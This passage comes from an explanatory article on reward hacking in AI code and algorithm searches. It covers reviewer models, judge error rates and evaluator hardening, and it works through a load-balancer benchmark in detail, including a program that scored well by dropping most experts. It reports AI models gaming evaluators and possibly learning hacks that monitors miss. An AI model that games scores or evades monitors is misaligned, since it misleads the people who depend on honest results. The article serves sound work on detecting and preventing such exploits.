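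A detector written for one benchmark can be more precise. *Reward hacking*, a personal blog post, describes one that analyses the structure of the code, costs less than a language-model judge, and makes no errors on hundreds of hand-labelled examples. The post says the detector generalises well, but the author refined it on those same examples, so the perfect score is weak evidence of its accuracy on new ones.

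Running a program twice can also reveal faults that make its output vary between runs. Wafer, a company that works on GPU programs, found a program that read beyond its allotted memory and returned whatever was there. Its output could fall within the permitted error, but it changed from run to run. Wafer now requires repeated runs to match bit for bit. This can reject correct GPU programs that add numbers in whatever order the processors finish, because rounding then makes the last digits vary. The evaluator can allow small differences between runs, but this may let some faulty programs pass.

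### A second model as reviewer

A language model can look for exploits that nobody has listed in advance. In Vesper, a reviewer agent reads each program after scoring and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper keeps rejected programs out of later prompts. The reviewer rejected 7.8 percent of the programs written by GPT-5.2-codex in one set-up and 16.6 percent in another, but none of those written by the weaker GPT-5.1-codex-mini.

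Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models hack more. The result fits that, but it comes from one task with two runs per set-up, and nobody reports checking the reviewer's verdicts by hand. Gabor and colleagues found the opposite trend among Anthropic's reasoning models, which hacked less as they solved more problems. They add that the hacking may have moved to harder problems than the ones they tested.

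The reviews used part of a fixed budget of 40 million tokens. They raised the tokens used per candidate program from 89,600 to 118,800, so the stronger model produced a quarter fewer candidates per run, 338 instead of 452. The reviews added much less to the cost in money than to the token count, because the reviewer was the cheaper model. If the review used all of the additional 29,200 tokens per candidate, it cost about 3 cents, compared with 88 cents for writing the program.

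The results show no clear benefit from the reviewer. Ishibashi and colleagues also ran the searches without it, instead discarding scores above 3 at the end.

| Model | Access to past attempts | Best score with reviewer | Best score without, after discarding scores above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | No | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
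| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

The simple cut-off did as well or better every time, although the paper's text says that reviewing helped the stronger model. The cut-off works because the circles' areas can't add up to more than the square's, which limits the total radius to √(26/π), or about 2.88, so any higher score must be false. A scheduler or a cache policy may have no such limit close to the best honest score, so a reviewer would be more useful there.

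Lange and colleagues use three language models to review GPU programs before the hardware test. The models predict whether a program will compile, use memory correctly and give the right numbers, and only the four proposals with the most favourable votes out of every eight go on to the GPU. On sets of 30 programs, half of them faulty, the predictions were right 82, 80 and 73 percent of the time. At those rates the reviewers must discard some good programs. That is tolerable when compiling each program takes at least a minute and the search can propose more, but their predictions would be a poor basis for disqualifying a finished result.

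### How reliable the judges are

EvilGenie is the most careful test of how well language-model judges detect these exploits. On the 145 problems with sound tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest run and missed no known hacks, and two other models made no errors. Across all problems, including the nine with faulty tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest runs and missed 2 of 12 hacks. Gabor and colleagues reviewed the runs that at least one automatic method had flagged but only a sample of the rest, so the judges may have missed other hacks.

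The mistake behind the one false accusation could recur in algorithm searches. GPT-5 classed a legitimate solution as a shortcut because its code contained an adjustable parameter, and most scheduling and packing programs contain several. At least one verdict on GSO is also debatable. GPT-5 sped up NumPy's exponential function for half-precision numbers by replacing it with a table of 65,536 stored answers, which Shetty and Jain call a cheat sheet. However, the table covers every possible input, because a half-precision number has only 16 bits. The better objection is that the replacement lacks other features of the original function.

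Gabor and colleagues warn that contest problems are probably much easier to judge than larger codebases with more complex goals. They cite ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of tasks that no honest program can pass, on which judges did substantially worse with real software projects than with contest problems. The false accusation rate was also higher on METR's more complex tasks, where Gabor and colleagues report that GPT-5 as a judge flagged 4.6 percent of honest runs and missed 16.7 percent of hacks.

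METR found 18 hacks among 789 runs by GPT-5. A judge with those error rates would catch 15 of them and also flag about 35 of the 771 honest runs, so only about 30% of its flags would be correct. A person can review 50 flagged runs, but a search that automatically deleted every flagged program would lose about one honest program in 22. It might lose a larger share of the fast ones, because an unusual method can look like a trick.

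The missed hacks are a bigger problem in a search. If the judge had a one-in-six chance of missing each of ten exploits, it would miss at least one 84 percent of the time, and that exploit could then become the winner. METR warns of a similar effect in training. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it, the model may learn hacks the monitor can't detect. METR suggests using the monitor to find exploits and then fixing the scoring code.

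### Repairing the evaluator

Some researchers look for exploits before anyone uses the benchmark. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, had strong models attack 1,968 command-line tasks and found that a model that saw only the task description could hack 323 of them (16 percent). Rajan did the same for tasks that involve fixing a bug in a real project, and checked each successful attack by running it beside the project's own fix.

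Of 49 such tasks, 22.4 percent accepted a wrong fix when the attacker was Claude Sonnet 4, and 57.8 percent did when it was the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as on the tests. These figures count a fix as wrong if its behaviour differs in any way from that of the project's fix. If only differences on inputs that the bug report mentions are counted, the rates are 8.2 and 21.8 percent.

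An audit can mistake legitimate programs for exploits. When Rajan didn't show the attacker the project's fix, 31 percent of its successful "exploits" turned out to be that fix. The first version of the audit had reported 14 tasks, or 28.6 percent, as vulnerable, and comparing the exploits with the fix removed three of them. This kind of comparison can also be too strict. Among 873 programs that had passed their tests and become training data for another model, 169 differed from the reference on an input that the bug report described. A model reviewer judged only 60 of these to be wrong and 91 to be harmless, with differences such as the order or format of the output.

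A vulnerable evaluator needs a new test that rejects the exploit but still accepts correct programs. Language models often fail to write one. Rajan checked 105 of their tests against the correct fix, and 61.9 percent of the tests rejected it. In a speed benchmark, a test like that would give legitimate fast programs a score of zero.

A judge didn't reliably catch the bad tests. It approved 61 tests as blocking an exploit, and running them showed that it was wrong about 30. After Rajan discarded every test that rejected the correct fix, the judge was still wrong about 16 of the remaining 42. In one trial, it marked 7 of 8 vulnerable tasks as repaired, but only one had been.

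Running each new test on a known good program and on the exploit shows whether it accepts the first and rejects the second. Rajan's checks on the 49 tasks cost $14.36 in model fees, plus a few hours of computing. In a later round, the same procedure produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes. For a runtime benchmark, the known good programs should include some that are unusually fast, because a test tried only on the slow baseline may reject the improvements the search is meant to find.

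## A full example: balancing load across processors

The ADRS load-balancing task, usually called EPLB (expert parallelism load balancer), gives half its score to balance and half to speed. However, the evaluator's code can make one half affect the score much more than the other.

### The task

A candidate program sets how many copies of each expert to make in a mixture-of-experts model and which GPUs hold them. Balance is the average load per GPU divided by the highest load. NVIDIA's *Expert Parallelism Load Balancer (EPLB) in SGLang* explains that when the load is uneven, some GPUs become bottlenecks and the whole system waits for them.

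In the benchmark, each layer of the model has 288 slots, nine on each of 32 GPUs, and each slot holds one copy of one expert. This would suit a model such as DeepSeek-V3, which has 256 experts per layer and would leave 32 slots for extra copies. The search starts from DeepSeek's open-source balancer, which works in three stages:

1. It assigns groups of experts to machines.
2. It gives each spare slot to the expert with the most load per copy.
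3. It places the copies on GPUs, heaviest first, always choosing the least-loaded GPU with a free slot.

### Equal balance at very different speeds

The blog post *Automating Algorithm Discovery* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an early set of runtimes. The longer study, *Let the Barbarians In*, reports a faster evolved program.

| Program | Runtime in the blog post | Runtime in the longer study | Balance |
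|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's open-source program | 540 ms | 693 ms | 0.66 |
| An AI company's private program | 19.6 ms | 19.5 ms | 0.66 |
| Best evolved program | 3.7 ms | 1.51 ms | 0.66 |

The evolved programs save time by skipping the search for the least-loaded GPU. They sort the copies by load and deal them out in a zigzag, from the first GPU to the last and then back again, which a few fast array operations can do at once. The result can be less balanced. Suppose six copies with loads of 10, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 go to two GPUs with three slots each. The zigzag gives the GPUs loads of 15 and 10, a balance of 0.83, while DeepSeek's method gives them 13 and 12, a balance of 0.96. On the benchmark's data, the two methods balanced the load about equally well.

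The speed-up had some practical value. A developer who added the balancer to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, says that DeepSeek's algorithm accounted for nearly half the time of each rearrangement. Copying experts between GPUs took the rest. The developer was commenting in melissapan's *Automating Algorithm Discovery*, a discussion of the post on the forum Hacker News. Another commenter asked how often rearrangements happen, which determines how much the saving matters.

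Suppose the work done between two rearrangements would take D seconds at perfect balance. It actually takes D divided by the balance, so raising the balance from 0.66 to 0.67 saves about 0.023 × D seconds. Cutting the balancer's runtime from 19.5 to 1.51 milliseconds saves 0.018 seconds, which is the larger saving only if D is less than 0.8 seconds. If D is a minute, the better balance saves 1.4 seconds. So once a balancer runs in 20 milliseconds, improving the balance is usually worth more than making the balancer faster. Speed is worth even less if the balancer can run in the background.

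### The score in the code

A later project reuses the evaluator from the study by Cheng and colleagues, and its version of the code computes

score = (balance + 0.002/T) / 2

where T is a time in seconds. The original may have differed, so conclusions about the published runs are inferences from this version and the published scores.

The formula uses balance across individual slots, which is different from the balance in the table of runtimes. The code also calculates balance across GPUs but leaves it out of the score. If two GPUs each hold one copy with a load of 3 and one with a load of 1, the GPUs are perfectly balanced, but the slot balance is 0.67 because the average slot load is 2 and the highest is 3.

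Moving copies between GPUs doesn't change the slot balance. A candidate could therefore skip the third stage and put the copies on GPUs in any order, which would save time without lowering its balance score. In a real system, this could leave one GPU with several of the busiest copies.

The study appears to have used slot balance too, judging by its published scores. Cheng and colleagues report 0.127 for the best human program and averages between 0.118 and 0.134 for the searches. A GPU balance of 0.66 would contribute 0.33 to the score, so the totals could be this low only if the runtime term were negative. A slot balance of about 0.25 and a runtime term close to zero would fit the published scores.

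### The simulation counts as runtime

The evaluator starts a timer, runs the candidate, simulates the model with the new placement, and stops the timer. It records the candidate's time separately, but the score uses the total. The simulation uses a slow Python loop over every expert in every layer. With 58 such layers, as in DeepSeek-V3, and 256 experts in each, the loop repeats 14,848 times. At an assumed 20 microseconds per repetition, the loop takes about 0.3 seconds.

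| Program | Candidate's runtime | Runtime term, candidate only | Runtime term, with a 0.3 s simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source | 693 ms | 0.003 | 0.0020 |
| Private | 19.5 ms | 0.10 | 0.0063 |
| Evolved | 1.51 ms | 1.32 | 0.0066 |

If T measured only the candidate's runtime, the evolved program's runtime term would be 1.32, while balance can't exceed 1. The runtime term would have no upper limit, so a useless program that ran in 1.51 milliseconds would score 0.66, more than a slow program with perfect balance. When T also includes the simulation, the runtime term can't exceed 0.002/0.3, or 0.0067, even for a program that takes no time.

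Cutting the time from 19.5 to 1.51 milliseconds then adds about 0.0002 to the score, as much as raising the balance by 0.0004. Timing noise could easily hide this gain, since a 5 percent error in the total time would be 15 or 16 milliseconds, almost as much as the 18 milliseconds saved.

The published averages also suggest that the timer included the simulation. If it had covered only the candidate, any run that produced the 1.51-millisecond program would have scored at least 0.66, and an average of three runs that included it would have been at least 0.22. No published average is above 0.134. (The program could have come from a separate run.)

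The stated weights are one half each in both cases, but the effective weights are nearly opposite. Suppose the serious candidates have slot balances between 0.24 and 0.27, roughly the range the published averages imply, and runtimes between 1.51 and 19.5 milliseconds. The balance term can then change the score by at most 0.015.

| What the timer covers | Movement from balance | Movement from runtime | Runtime's share |
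|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate only | 0.015 | 0.61 | 98% |
| Candidate and a 0.3 s simulation | 0.015 | 0.0002 | 1% |

The search found a fast program even though the score gave little reward for speed. The prompt may explain this. The prompt, which Luo and colleagues reprint, contains instructions to improve the balance and to reduce the algorithm's execution time, without mentioning weights. A model can write fast code by following those instructions, regardless of the score. Another possibility is that the published program came from a run with a different version of the evaluator.

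Timing only the candidate would fix the measurement, but the runtime term would then need a ceiling or a much smaller weight. It would be simpler to require a GPU balance of at least 0.66 and then rank programs by runtime. This fits the aim described by the vLLM developer, which is to improve speed "while maintaining the same balance factor".

### Ignoring 97 percent of the experts

Cheng and colleagues report that one program achieved a high balance by giving zero weight to 97 percent of the experts. They responded by requiring at least one copy of every expert, which suggests that the program had made no copies of those experts. With 256 experts per layer, about eight would remain, and a real model would have no expert to send most of its text to.

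The program scored well because the evaluator measured balance only on the load it could assign to a slot. In a simple example, four experts, A to D, have loads of 60, 20, 12 and 8, and five GPUs have one slot each, so slot balance and GPU balance are the same. Placing each expert once leaves one spare slot, which should go to a second copy of A.

| Placement | Slot loads | Load left out | Balance if the evaluator ignores that load | Balance if it adds that load to the first slot |
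|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, C, D | 30, 30, 20, 12, 8 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| A, A, A, A, A | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| C, A, A, A, B | 12, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 8 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

When the evaluator ignores the missing load, five copies of A give perfect balance. A program could exploit the benchmark in the same way by putting one expert in all 288 slots. That placement is a partial solution, like the schedule with one transaction, so no choice of weights would fix the problem.

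Leaving experts out could also raise the runtime term. For an expert without copies, the simulation can skip looking up the slots and adding load to them. If this halves the time for each skipped expert, a 0.3-second simulation would take about 0.15 seconds when 97 percent of experts are missing. That would add 0.003 to the score, more than 16 times the gain from cutting the balancer's runtime from 19.5 to 1.51 milliseconds.

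### Two repairs

The later project's evaluator lets a program leave out experts, but it adds the load of any expert without a copy to the first slot, as the last column of the table shows. This stops the extreme exploit, because five copies of A now score only 0.38.

Smaller omissions can still raise the score. In the last row, the program leaves out D and puts C, the lightest expert it kept, in the first slot. The evaluator adds D's load of 8 to C's load of 12, so every slot ends up with 20 and the balance is perfect. In effect, the first slot can hold any number of unpopular experts, which leaves the other slots for popular ones. If the evaluator instead added the missing load to the busiest slot, the balance would be 20/28, or 0.71, which is still better than that of the complete placement.

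A program could produce the last row without being designed to exploit anything. Cheng and colleagues report that GEPA, one of the search systems, rediscovered Hamilton's method, which the United States once used to divide seats in Congress among the states. The method gives each expert its exact share of the slots, rounded down, then gives the leftover slots to the experts with the largest remainders. In the example, the shares are 3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, so A gets three copies, B gets one, C gets the leftover slot, and D gets nothing. Congress avoids this outcome by guaranteeing every state a seat, and a balancer can avoid it by giving every expert one copy before dividing the spare slots.

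Requiring at least one copy of every expert rejects both incomplete placements in the table. This is a better fix than penalizing missing load, because a model needs all its experts, even those it rarely uses. The requirement is also easy to meet, since the starting program already meets it. Penalizing missing load would give partial credit to nearly complete placements, but a search that starts from a complete placement hardly needs that.

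Search agents may still benefit from leaving experts out. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) prints an agent's notes on the task, in which the agent lists the one-copy rule as something that didn't work because it "caused infeasible allocations". With 288 slots and 256 experts, one copy each always fits, so the problem was probably how the agent applied the rule. The notes don't show whether its best program left any experts out.

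According to the same notes, dividing copies across all the machines at once, without first assigning groups of experts to machines, produced a large gain. DeepSeek's program assigns the groups first because GPUs in the same machine can exchange data faster. The score doesn't include the time needed to send data between machines, so this gain could disappear in a real system.

Neither repair checks whether a program has used more slots than exist. The evaluator reads the number of copies of each expert and the slots they occupy, but it never adds up the copies or checks that each slot holds only one. A program could report that every expert has 288 copies, one in every slot, which on real GPUs would require each slot to hold 256 experts. The simulation would then spread each expert's load evenly and compute a balance of 1, with no expert missing.

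*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) describes a stricter version of the task used in the benchmark MLS-Bench. Each expert must have at least one copy, the copies in a layer must add up to the number of slots, and every GPU must hold the same number of copies. Copies from one group of experts must also stay on one machine. If the evaluator enforces all these rules, they block the missing experts and the impossible copies. The score runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 corresponds to the strongest baseline, so a reader can tell whether a program improves on existing methods.

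### Testing on the next interval

The benchmark divides a recording of expert loads into intervals of 100 steps. The candidate program receives the loads from one interval, and the evaluator tests its placement on the next. This is realistic, because an operator also has to choose a placement before knowing future demand. It penalises a program that fits the interval it was given too closely.

The agent's best program in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* may allow for such changes. According to the agent's notes, the program used an exponent of about 0.825 to reduce the advantage of popular experts. If it raises each load to that power before dividing the copies, an expert with 16 times another's load gets about ten times as many copies. That makes sense if some experts will be less popular in the next interval.

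Measuring balance on the next interval's loads doesn't reveal missing experts, though. A program that fills every slot with copies of one expert has perfect balance whenever that expert receives work. A program that drops only the experts that were idle in the last interval also keeps its balance score if the evaluator ignores their load when they become busy again.

This test also doesn't prevent a search from fitting the recording as a whole. Every candidate runs on the same sequence of intervals, so a program could recognise one interval and return a stored placement for the next. Tuned constants are a subtler risk. The agent found that results got worse when the exponent moved far from 0.825 in either direction, but the best value could differ for another model or another mix of requests. The requests in Cheng and colleagues' recording come from two datasets, one of chatbot conversations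 and one of school mathematics problems. MLS-Bench also tests programs on hidden model configurations, which can show whether such a constant works beyond the cases used to choose it.
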